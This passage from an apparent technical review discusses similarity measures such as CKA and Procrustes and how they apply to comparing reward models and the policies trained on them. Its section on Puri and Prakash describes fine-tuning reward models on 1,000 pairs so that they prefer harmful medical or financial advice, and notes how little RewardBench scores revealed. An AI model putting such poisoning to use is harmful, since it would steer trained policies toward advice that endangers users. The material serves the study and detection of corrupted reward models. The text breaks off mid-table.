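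Researchers trained a network to change its CKA heat map while keeping its outputs the same. Making all its layers look similar lowered its accuracy from 85.9 to 85.5 per cent, and making them all look different lowered it to 85.4 per cent. Other versions of the network produced heat maps shaped like a Christmas tree and a carrot. In the network whose layers were made to look similar, training had moved some images of a single class away from the rest, although the training objective did not require this.

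Moving a reward model's hidden states at right angles to the reward direction doesn't change its rewards, but it can change the similarity score. If one model gives an extreme hidden state to an empty response or a response in an unexpected language, that response could make two models with identical rewards look unrelated. A few inputs can also raise the similarity score. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high similarity between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant images.

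A CKA score can depend mainly on a few responses that are far from the average. A researcher can check for this by removing those responses and recomputing CKA. A large change in the score indicates the problem. Davari and colleagues point out that it is harder to rule out when nobody knows how a model was trained. This is the case for many reward models that people download.

### Deleting components that matter

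CKA weights components by their variance, so it can miss small ones that a reward depends on. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured how much of a language model's representation can be removed before each measure detects the loss.

One study took the last layer of BERT, an early language model with 768 neurons per layer, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. At each stage, it trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. It also measured the distance between the reduced hidden states and the originals, and counted a deletion as detectable once this distance exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. The classifier started at 80 per cent accuracy, where guessing would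 give 50 per cent.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the loss, only about 23 of the 768 components were left.

PWCCA detected the loss earliest but failed a different test. Under PWCCA, the seventh layer of one BERT model was further from the seventh layer of a model trained with another seed than from any other layer in its own network. CKA was much better at distinguishing differences between layers from differences between seeds. Ding and colleagues concluded that Procrustes was the best compromise. It also did consistently well in a larger set of tests, which measured whether greater distances corresponded to greater differences in accuracy.

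*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) helps explain the difference between CKA and Procrustes. CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, while normalised Bures similarity, a relative of Procrustes, depends on the variance itself. Angular Procrustes converts the Bures score into an angle, which makes it more sensitive when two models are nearly identical.

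In the earlier example with cooking and legal questions, CKA was 0.9999. The Bures similarity is 0.990, and angular Procrustes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.91. That is an improvement, but 0.91 is still high for two models with unrelated rewards.

Ding and colleagues' deletion test would be easy to repeat on a reward model. A researcher could delete components from the model's last hidden state, apply the existing reward head to what is left, and record how far accuracy falls before each measure gives a distance larger than the one between models trained from different seeds. This would show how large a change in the reward each measure could miss.

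### A few enormous activations

In many language models, a few neurons have activations far larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) recorded activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. In the middle layers of models with such extreme values, one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, while in models without them it took hundreds of components.

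Because CKA squares the variances, even the lower figure is enough to dominate the score. Suppose one direction has 50 per cent of the variance and 100 other directions share the rest equally. If two models agree on the first direction and on nothing else, their CKA is

0.5² / (0.5² + 100 × 0.005²) = 0.99

CKA would be 0.9999 if that direction held 90 per cent of the variance. A neuron with a large but constant activation does not affect CKA, because centring removes the constant, but it can distort cosine-based RSA when the activations are not centred.

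The risk from outliers depends on the layer and the tokens. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), outliers in layer outputs appear in early layers, persist through the middle ones and diminish towards the end. They occur mainly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Averaging over all of a response's tokens therefore includes them in the comparison. Using the final token may avoid them, but every response should then end with the same token. If some end in a full stop and others do not, punctuation could account for much of the variance.

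The last layer has a different kind of outlier: neurons that take extreme values for most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that these neurons help language models predict common words. Reward models don't predict words, but they usually start from language models that did, so two reward models built on the same checkpoint may share these neurons. Part of their similarity would then have nothing to do with preferences.

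One way to check whether a few high-variance neurons dominate the score is to drop them and compute it again. Another is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, so that every neuron counts equally. Standardising makes the score sensitive to rotation, because the result then depends on which directions happen to be neurons. It also amplifies neurons that carry only noise. It is best to report the scores with and without the adjustment.

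### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in almost any network, including an untrained one, especially in the early layers. Two networks can therefore place the same texts close together simply because those texts are similar.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two networks with no useful function by separately adding heavy random noise to every weight of an image classifier. The two networks had a CKA of 0.99 in the first layer. A trained network and a fine-tuned version of it scored 0.95, although they should have much more in common. The demonstration used only 20 images, so small-sample inflation probably contributed to both scores.

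Their correction subtracts the similarity of the inputs before comparing the models. Let K₀ be the table of inner products between the raw inputs, and K a model's table of inner products between hidden states. For each model, one computes

K − αK₀

choosing α so that as little as possible remains, then discards any negative eigenvalues and calculates CKA on the result. The scores became 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the right order. In a larger test, the researchers checked how often each measure rated a pair of trained networks as clearly more similar than random ones. Across the network's blocks of layers, the correction raised the average success rate from 24 to 50 per cent for CKA and from 2 to 25 per cent for RSA. None of the measures succeeded in the deeper blocks, perhaps because the networks had learned from different kinds of images.

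In neuroscience, high RSA scores have led researchers to describe image classifiers as good models of human vision. The workshop paper *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that this conflicts with the networks' failure to explain most experiments on human vision. It shows that two systems that classify objects can easily obtain a high RSA score. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, also connect contradictory findings about primates and neural networks to RSA. The problem arises because image features often vary together, so a system that relies on shape and another that relies on texture could both put the same images close together.

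Preference data have the same weakness when good answers are usually long. Subtracting input similarity would not separate quality from length, so the researcher needs responses in which the two vary independently.

For reward models built on the same checkpoint, the checkpoint's hidden states may be a better choice of K₀ than the raw text. Subtracting them would leave the similarity that preference training added, which is usually what the researcher wants to know.

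### Noise that hides a shared representation

Irrelevant activity can also make two models look less alike than they are. Suppose two networks contain the same pattern of activity in k dimensions, but the second also has many neurons with random activity. *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that as the noise grows, CKA falls to roughly √(k/n) or less, where n is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. Even this remaining similarity comes from small-sample inflation, because the noisy network's matrix of inner products is nearly diagonal.

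Adding noise to a network's activity can lower its CKA similarity to another network, even if both solve the task in the same way. Qian and Pehlevan had to avoid this because they were penalising similarity to an earlier network to train new ones that solved the task differently. Instead of CKA, they penalised how well linear regression could reconstruct the earlier network's activity from the new network's, a measure that extra noise does not affect.

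Regression in both directions would be useful for reward models too. If model A's hidden states predict model B's well but B's predict A's badly, then A probably encodes most of the information that B does, and more. CKA would give only one low number for the pair. As with stitching, the regression should be tested on responses that weren't used to fit it.

Noise can also come from the texts. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, studied the similarity between an image model and 16 language models that read captions of the same scenes. Each caption mentions some details and omits others, and this variation lowers CKA. Kutlu splits the measured score into three factors:

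measured CKA = CKA* × A_x × A_y, with A = ‖B‖ / ‖B + W/r‖

CKA* is the similarity once caption-specific variation has averaged out, and each A is the reliability of one side of the comparison. B is the covariance between neurons due to differences between scenes, W is the covariance due to differences between captions of the same scene, and r is the number of captions averaged. If W equals B, reliability is 0.5 with one caption and 0.8 with four averaged.

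This formula used only two captions per video clip to predict the score for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions, with a mean error of at most 0.004. The correction also changed the ranking of the models. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored above every model with 7 billion parameters when each scene had one caption, but it fell behind the Pythia family of language models on the video clips after correction.

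To apply this to reward models, a researcher could write several paraphrases of each response. The two models should get different paraphrases, because shared wording would inflate their similarity. Kutlu applies a similar rule when comparing two models of the same type. But in reward models, sensitivity to wording may be the fault under investigation. If one model rewards a flowery style, averaging over paraphrases would hide it, so the researcher should examine each model's reliability factor as closely as the corrected score.

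### Measures that disagree

The measures often rank models differently. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 language models of about 7 billion parameters, using the last token's representation in the last layer. It applied four measures that all ignore rotation and overall scale. On a set of common-sense questions, the average Spearman correlation between the measures' scores for pairs of models was only 0.35. Falcon stood out as unusual on two of the measures but not on the other two.

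On programming problems, with two code models added, the correlation between measures was 0.65. Changing the questions mattered as much as changing the measure. Scores from the common-sense questions and the programming problems had an average correlation of 0.34. The researchers suggest that a few large dimensions may prevent measures that use cosine similarity from detecting other differences. Someone who tried several measures on two reward models and reported only one could probably make the models look either similar or different.

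*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, ICLR 2025) is a benchmark for testing similarity measures. It includes 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Testing a measure requires models whose true similarity is known, and the benchmark establishes this in two ways.

The first two tests use ten models that differ only in their random seeds, and check whether pairs with less similar hidden states also differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. Researchers could run the same tests on reward models, with scores in place of class labels. As the paper acknowledges, differences in prediction may come from the final classifier rather than the hidden states, and differences in score may likewise come from the reward head.

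The other four tests use models that differ by design:

- Some models learn from correct labels, and others from partly or wholly random ones.
- Some learn from data in which an artificial feature gives away the label, and others from data in which that feature is less reliable.
- Some learn from altered versions of the training examples, which should make them less sensitive to such changes.
- Within one network, neighbouring layers should be more similar than distant ones.

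In the first three of these, a good measure should rate models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. The test with the artificial feature is the closest to reward hacking, since a reward model that relies on length has also learned a shortcut. The feature appears at random in the test inputs, which can reveal whether the models rely on it. However, all the models are classifiers, and the largest language model has 1.7 billion parameters.

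Klabunde and colleagues built six tests because they see no general standard of similarity that a measure should match, so doing well on one test does not guarantee doing well on another. Ding and colleagues found the same problem with five measures. Procrustes did well on most of their tests, but no measure did significantly better than chance on the group of tests that concerned accuracy on unfamiliar data. Those tests are the most relevant to reward models, which have to score unfamiliar responses once a policy starts to change.

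### Controls for a reward-model comparison

A raw score needs a zero point. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* sets one by shuffling:

1. Compute the similarity score s for the two models.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's table, so that its hidden states no longer match the other model's responses, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
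4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

If s is 0.85 and τ is 0.81, the calibrated score is only 0.21. When a researcher searches every pair of layers for the best match, that match will score high even between unrelated networks. The researcher must therefore run the same search on each shuffle, using one shuffle for all the layers of a model.

The correction can weaken published findings. Earlier work had reported that language models become more similar to image models as they improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the comparison for 204 pairs, and calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of shared nearest neighbours, the average fraction of each item's 10 closest items that are the same in both models. For n items, the chance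 level of this measure is 10/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 1,000 items, regardless of width.

Free shuffling is too weak a test for reward models, because two models would pass it just by separating cooking questions from legal ones. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the rows are interchangeable, but responses to the same prompt form a group. Shuffling responses only within each prompt solves both problems. In the cooking and legal example, the CKA of 0.9999 would easily exceed the scores from free shuffling, given enough responses. Within-prompt shuffling keeps the topics matched, so the shuffled scores would also be at least 0.9999, and the calibrated score would be zero.

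Shuffling shows whether two models share anything. Judging whether they differ more than expected requires a baseline of reward models that differ only in their seeds, as in Ding and colleagues' test. If such models have a CKA of 0.94 with one another, a CKA of 0.93 between two models trained with different recipes is unremarkable. Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds need separate baselines, because Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models disagreed more when their pretraining seeds differed than when only their fine-tuning seeds did.

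Every score should be debiased and reported with an interval. The interval usually comes from the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and records how much the score varies. For reward models, the bootstrap should draw whole prompts with all their responses, because responses to one prompt are not independent. But a prompt drawn twice puts identical texts in the sample, and comparing them brings back the inflation that debiasing removed. Kutlu avoids this with a bootstrap that gives repeated items more weight instead of copying them. Xiong and colleagues warn that the bootstrap becomes unreliable when the distance between two models is close to zero, and suggest a shuffling test for that case.

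Usama and Chang reported 95 per cent intervals for averages over 91 pairs of models. Those pairs came from 14 models, each of which appears in 13 pairs, so an interval that treated the pairs as independent would be too narrow.

The number of responses needed for a stable similarity score depends on the measure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable across 500 random samples of 10,000 images. RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth varied slightly more than that even with samples of 30,000, because it depends on fine details of particular images.

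Researchers should choose at least two measures with different weaknesses before seeing any results. Debiased CKA and Procrustes both favour high-variance directions, though Procrustes does so less, and shared nearest neighbours ignore how far apart distant responses are. Linear regression tested on new responses can find shared information that CKA misses because of noise. Disagreement between these measures can help show what two reward models have in common. High CKA with poor regression, for example, suggests that the models share their highest-variance directions and little else.

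## What comparisons of reward models' internals have found

The most direct test would be to record the hidden states of two separately trained reward models on the same responses and compute a similarity score with a method such as CKA, RSA or SVCCA. Literature searches up to December 2026 found no published study that does this for language reward models. The available evidence comes from studies that examined reward models' internals for narrower purposes.

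Christian and colleagues came closest to such a comparison by applying the logic of representational similarity analysis (RSA) to the scores of ten reward models. They compared a table of correlations between the models' token rankings with tables of what the models had in common. Sharing a developer or being close in size explained little beyond what benchmark rank and base model did.

Results from other kinds of network suggest what CKA would show for reward models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares four robot-control models that started from the same backbone and learned different sets of tasks. Their CKA with one another was at least 0.998 in a middle layer and 0.973 to 0.992 in the last. Each comparison used only 30 images, which may have inflated these values somewhat, but *PRISM* (2026) likewise reports values above 0.998 between language models before and after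 reinforcement learning. Between models from different families, the late-layer drop in CKA that Usama and Chang found exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs. CKA would therefore probably make two reward models look almost identical if they were built on the same checkpoint, but not if they were built on different ones, whatever preferences they had learned.

### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much of a reward model's behaviour comes from the language model it started as. They tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, on 54 variants of the "greatest thing ever" question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They used answers from a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern individual goals ("success",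 "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the question about the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized, with Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) from 0.40 to 0.43. In a search of all the tokens the models shared, the Gemma models' ten highest-ranked answers included five communion words on average and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

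To find the source of the difference, the researchers recorded the probability that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model.

A second method treats the difference between two language models as a reward model. If a policy starts from π₁ and maximises reward with a KL penalty of strength λ, the best possible policy π₂ gives each answer a probability proportional to π₁ · exp(r/λ). Solving for the reward gives

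r(x, y) = λ · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + C(x)

so for any two language models, this formula gives the reward that would turn the first into the second. In practice, the largest ratios belong to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities for the token. For the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" came first out of 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with size.

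The ten public reward models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the same two small models with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then held steady. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, more data reduced the gap, and closing it took about 100,000 pairs.

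Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma ones, and the gap between them and the Llama models remained even with the most data. Two public reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a training method designed to keep the hidden states useful for generating text, which may also have preserved the bias.

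All of these results come from scores and output probabilities, so finding the difference did not require hidden states. The tests also used one-word answers and mostly followed one contrast in values. Still, the results suggest that a shared base model could dominate any measure of internal similarity. Preference training directly changes the differences between scores and only indirectly changes everything else in the hidden states. If the base model still affects the scores after training on 100,000 comparisons, it probably affects the rest of the hidden states at least as much. A high CKA between two Llama-based reward models might therefore mostly reflect their shared base model, and a low CKA between a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based one would not show that they prefer different answers.

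Researchers could separate the influence of the base model from that of the preference data by training each of several base models on each of several preference datasets. They would then compare the CKA of reward models that share a base but not their data with the CKA of those that share data but not a base. Christian and colleagues have released the models from their controlled runs, which cover several base models and two data sources, so much of this could be done without training new models.

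### Following the score through the layers

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared two of the ten public models more closely. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has an ordinary reward head. ArmoRM, built on Llama 3 8B, has 19 outputs for different qualities of a response, and a small network sets how much each output counts based on the prompt. ArmoRM therefore has no single reward direction, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 weight vectors.

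The method applies the reward head too early. At each layer ℓ, it computes

score at layer ℓ = w·h^(ℓ) + b

for the preferred and the rejected response, and tracks how the difference between the two grows. Nadaf ran this on about 695 RewardBench pairs per model. In the Skywork model, the difference reached half of its final size about 90 per cent of the way through the network, for all four qualities tested (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity). In ArmoRM, it did so between 64 and 78 per cent of the way through on average, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair.

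Nadaf concludes that the Skywork model forms its preferences late. But w is the relevant direction only in the last layer, so an earlier layer could already separate good responses from bad ones along a different direction, which later layers then turn towards w. The method would miss the preference until then.

The two models' curves were similar, with correlations of 0.85 for helpfulness, 0.81 for safety and 0.84 for correctness. Each figure comes from one representative pair of responses, and Nadaf offers them only as a reason to run a larger study. Two curves that both stay low and rise near the end will correlate strongly whatever the models prefer. The two models' base models are also closely related.

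The library can also break a score into parts. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, so the final score is a sum:

r = w·(input embedding) + Σ over layers of (w·attention output + w·feed-forward output) + b

For each quality, Nadaf listed the ten parts that most often made large contributions, then compared the lists within each model. Overlap here is the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was 0.82 to 1.00 in the Skywork model, so any two lists shared nine or ten of their ten parts. In ArmoRM it was 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared parts. The Skywork model apparently uses largely the same parts to judge all four qualities, while ArmoRM's parts are more specialised. A comparison of scores would not reveal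 this difference, and the difference does not indicate which responses either model would favour.

A part's large contribution also does not show that the score depends on that part. Nadaf tested this with activation patching, which replaces one part's activations on the preferred response with its activations on the rejected one and measures how much the score changes. Ranking the 64 parts by contribution gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of patching, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On the helpfulness example, the Skywork model's last feed-forward part contributed 5.6 points to the score difference, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward part, which contributed little, changed the score by 30 points.

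This test used only one pair of responses per quality, so the exact correlations mean little. The gap is still plausible, because other late parts can compensate for a missing one, while patching an early part passes information about the wrong text to every later layer. Two reward models with the same list of top contributors could therefore depend on different parts.

Nadaf also estimated directions for six concepts from contrasting examples and measured the cosine of each with the reward direction. In the Skywork model all six cosines were positive, including those for confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25), which are near opposites. The directions may share something unrelated to their labels, such as general fluency. Verbosity had a cosine of 0.32, which suggests a bias towards long answers, but in a direct test the model scored the longer version lower. That test had three pairs, too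 few to tell which result is right.

The sharpest contrast between the models came from their scores. The Skywork model penalised confident wording and heavy formatting, while ArmoRM rewarded both. Each comparison used two pairs of responses, but a developer could repeat it with hundreds of pairs and without access to the models' internals.

### Labelled qualities

Another approach tests whether the hidden states encode qualities that people have labelled. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) froze each reward model, took its hidden state at the final token and trained a linear classifier to predict human labels. They did this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per quality.

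The reward models differed most clearly in harmlessness. In the two-label version of the test, classifiers were right 90.9 per cent of the time on GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, but only 54.5 per cent of the time on the smaller RM-Gemma-2B. Size does not fully explain this gap, since classifiers reached 74.0 per cent on GPM-Gemma-2B, which is the same size as RM-Gemma-2B. The results for complexity are less informative, because five reward models from at least three families all scored exactly 90.9 per cent, as they would if the classifiers had given nearly every response the same label.

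Average accuracy was 79.6 per cent for the best model and 75.2 per cent for a baseline built on the same Llama model. Wang and colleagues describe their baselines as reward models trained on open preference data, so the gap does not measure how much preference training adds to an ordinary language model. They also report that accuracy on these tests correlates strongly with how well policies perform after training against the reward models, which makes the tests useful for choosing a reward model.

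The researchers also tried to identify which quality a reward model relies on when it scores a particular response. They grouped the hidden states of labelled examples into clusters and measured the distance from the new response's hidden state to each cluster's centre. They took a short distance as a sign that the model relied on that cluster's quality. But the distance depends on every direction of the hidden state, and the reward head doesn't use most of them. A short distance can therefore show that a response resembles harmful examples, but not that the model lowered its score for that reason.

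Probing can reveal information that a reward model encodes but does not use, which its scores cannot reveal. But scoring pairs of harmful and harmless answers is a more direct way to test whether two models reward harmlessness differently.

ArmoRM should be easier to examine because its 19 outputs are labelled, but in an informal analysis the results for those outputs depended heavily on the test data. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, only one output passed a test that included agreeing with people at least 65 per cent of the time. On RewardBench, 17 passed. The verbosity output scored the preferred response higher in 39 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs, but it scored the wordier response higher in 95 per cent of 200 pairs chosen to differ mainly in verbosity. The output therefore does measure verbosity, which is not what the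 HH-RLHF annotators were judging.

The same analysis found that many of the outputs move together. The helpfulness and correctness scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Yet the 19 weight vectors were close to perpendicular overall, and the angles between them explained only 28 per cent of the variation in how strongly the scores correlated. This is possible because the correlation also depends on the hidden states:

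correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose there are two neurons, w₁ reads only the first and w₂ reads only the second. If the hidden states have a variance of 100 along the direction in which both neurons rise together, and 1 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls, the two scores correlate at 99/101, or 0.98. Comparing the weight vectors of two reward heads can therefore make them look unrelated when they rank nearly all responses the same way. Correlating their scores avoids this mistake.

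### Training for helpfulness, harmlessness or both

The studies so far compared finished models with different training histories, whereas Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, controlled the training themselves. They trained each of six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families separately on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness half, and on both. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced 54 reward models.

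The scores alone show a large difference between the models on XSTest, a test containing requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that only look dangerous. The harmlessness models preferred the right response for 98.7 per cent of the first kind and 5.8 per cent of the second, so they had essentially learned to reward refusals. The helpfulness models had the opposite problem, with 11.5 and 91.4 per cent. Models trained on both fell in between, at 86.1 and 63.9 per cent.

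To look for the cause, the researchers selected the tenth of neurons with the highest average activation on each model's own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models' selections overlapped by about 50 per cent, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either selection. Random selections with the same number of neurons per layer overlapped by 30 per cent. (Two tenths drawn from the whole network would overlap by only about 5 per cent, so the selected neurons must be concentrated in certain layers.)

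Some of this overlap probably comes from the language model that both models started from, since neurons that were highly active before preference training may have stayed that way. Measuring each selection's overlap with the original model's most active neurons would show how much of the overlap this explains.

Setting the selected neurons to zero in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on safety tasks by about 12 points on average, but raised accuracy on the harmless XSTest requests by 27 points. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support one objective while suppressing the other. However, nearly all the changes on the safety tests moved accuracy towards chance, and scores clustered around zero, so removing the neurons may just have weakened whatever preference the model had.

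The experiments on the mixed models are more convincing. Removing the neurons shared by both selections lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons unique to either selection lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. With an overlap of 50 per cent, the shared group is about twice the size of each unique group, but that difference is too small to explain the result by itself.

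The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. A task counted as +1 if both transfers changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On safety tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, both groups averaged close to zero. At least for safety, the two objectives seem to compete for the same neurons. Scores can show that a mixed model compromises between its objectives, but not where in the network they conflict.

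### The same internal change with opposite preferences

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an internal measure can detect a dangerous difference between reward models. Puri and Prakash further trained two public Skywork models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the harmful answer marked as preferred. They trained a control version on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as preferred.

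The researchers tested all versions on 799 new pairs of harmful and sound advice from eight fields, including law, sport and home repairs. The table gives the results for the Llama model.

| Version | Harmful answer scored higher | Average score of harmful answer minus sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | −37.1 |
| Trained on politeness | 9.5% | −3.0 |
| Trained on harmful medical advice | 87.6% | +2.6 |
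| Trained on harmful financial advice | 97.6% | +3.6 |

Puri and Prakash measured the average angle between the final hidden states of the two answers in a pair. The angle was 27.6 degrees in the original model, about 3.5 degrees after harmful training and about 4 degrees after politeness training. The politeness-trained model still preferred sound advice in over 90 per cent of pairs, so a small angle is not in itself a sign of damage. The shrinkage evidently comes from training on a narrow dataset, whatever the data contain.

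The result also depends on which token's hidden state the researcher records. When Puri and Prakash averaged the hidden states over the whole response (mean pooling), the angle in the harmful Llama model fell only from 28.8 to 22.5 degrees, so a comparison that used this method would have mostly missed the change.

The angle between the reward direction w and the average hidden state of a set of answers did separate the harmful versions from the control. After harmful training, this angle was smaller for the harmful answers than for the sound ones, which did not happen after politeness training. However, an answer's score is the length of w times the length of its hidden state h times the cosine of the angle between them, plus a constant b. Since the reward head barely changed during training, the angle mostly repeats information already in the score.

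An ordinary benchmark would have shown the problem only weakly. The Llama model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training and to 79.0 after the financial training. Both scores were still above the unmodified Qwen model's 77.9. The Llama model's safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 85.3 after the medical training and 89.8 after the financial training. Scoring pairs of harmful and sound advice made the problem obvious without access to hidden states.

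Puri and Prakash did not compute CKA between their models. If they had, the harmful and polite versions might well have scored as more similar to each other than to the original, because both had undergone the same compression.

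## Comparing a reward model with the policy trained on it

A policy learns from a reward model's scores, so it could come to share some of the reward model's internal organisation. This similarity is harder to measure than the similarity between two reward models, because the policy and the reward model use their final hidden states differently. At the last token of a response, the reward model's is used to compute a score, while the policy's is used to predict the next token, usually an end-of-turn marker.

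The similarity score between a reward model and the policy trained on it may be high only because both networks started as copies of the same checkpoint. It may also be low, especially in the last layers, only because the reward model scores text while the policy writes it.

### Three comparisons instead of one

To separate these explanations, a researcher can compute three similarity scores on the same texts:

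1. starting checkpoint and reward model
2. starting checkpoint and policy
3. reward model and policy

Suppose the trained policy has a CKA of 0.90 with the reward model. If the starting checkpoint scored 0.80, the policy has moved closer to the reward model, but if the checkpoint also scored 0.90, the policy has moved no closer. It is best to repeat the comparison at several training steps, because a policy could approach the reward model early on and move away later.

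If all three networks share a checkpoint, the researcher can also test whether the reward model and the policy moved in the same direction. Their hidden states have the same length and, at least initially, the same neurons, so it makes sense to subtract one table from another. Let d_R be the distance from the checkpoint's table to the reward model's, d_P the distance from the checkpoint's to the policy's, and d_RP the distance between the reward model's and the policy's. These are the sides of a triangle, and the cosine of the angle at the checkpoint is

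cos θ = (d_R² + d_P² − d_RP²) / (2 · d_R · d_P)

If d_R is 10, d_P is 2 and the two changes are orthogonal, d_RP will be about 10.2. If d_RP is 9.8 instead, the cosine between the changes is 0.20, so the two networks changed partly in the same direction.

Some shared movement could come from the training set-up, since both networks process similar prompts in the same chat format. A useful control would be a second policy trained from the same checkpoint against a different reward model. The first policy should end up closer than the second to the first policy's reward model, by a larger margin than random seeds alone produce.

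If the reward model comes from a different model family from the policy, the researcher can't use subtraction but can still check whether the policy's CKA with the reward model rises above its value at the start of training.

### Fixed texts and the policy's own responses

Researchers can compare the two networks on a fixed set of texts or on the policy's latest responses. With a fixed set, any change in the comparison score comes from the networks. But a fixed set may not contain the kind of response the policy has learned to write, such as one full of apologies.

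The policy's own responses do contain it, but they change during training, which can change the score even if the networks stay the same. Suppose a reward model and a policy both encode whether a response apologises, as +3 or −3, and each also encodes one unrelated feature with a variance of 1. If half of the responses apologise, the shared feature has a variance of 9, and CKA is 81/82, or 0.99. If 99 per cent apologise, its variance drops to 0.36 and CKA drops to 0.11, because a feature that hardly varies contributes little to CKA.

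The solution is to run all three networks on both kinds of text. If the starting checkpoint's CKA with the reward model falls just as sharply on the policy's new responses, the responses caused the drop.

*DCRL* (2026) tracks linear CKA and Procrustes distance between a policy and a reward model at every training step. The reward model writes a judgement of each response, and *DCRL* converts the response and the judgement into vectors and compares those instead of hidden states. The paper calls this a practical proxy. The measured similarity could rise just because the reward model started quoting more of each response.

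Similarity on a fixed set of texts also would not show how well a reward model suits a particular policy. Razin and colleagues found in experiments that the best reward model depends on the policy, and they proved that this can happen even when the policies are equally good on average. Their proof uses two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different excellent response and the same low score to all others. If a policy almost never produces the first model's high-scoring response, it learns slowly from that model but may learn quickly from the second.

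### How far reinforcement learning moves a policy

The comparison between a starting checkpoint and its policy has the best evidence of the three. *PRISM* took three language models with eight billion parameters each and gave them mid-training, an extra round of training on about 27 billion tokens that included mathematics, code and science. It then applied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. At each stage, it averaged the hidden states over the tokens in each of 200 fixed texts and computed linear CKA for every layer. The table gives the lowest CKA score in any layer on school mathematics problems and the share of attempts at harder problems that succeeded.

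| Model | Lowest CKA, before and after mid-training | Lowest CKA, before and after reinforcement learning | Success rate before reinforcement learning | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
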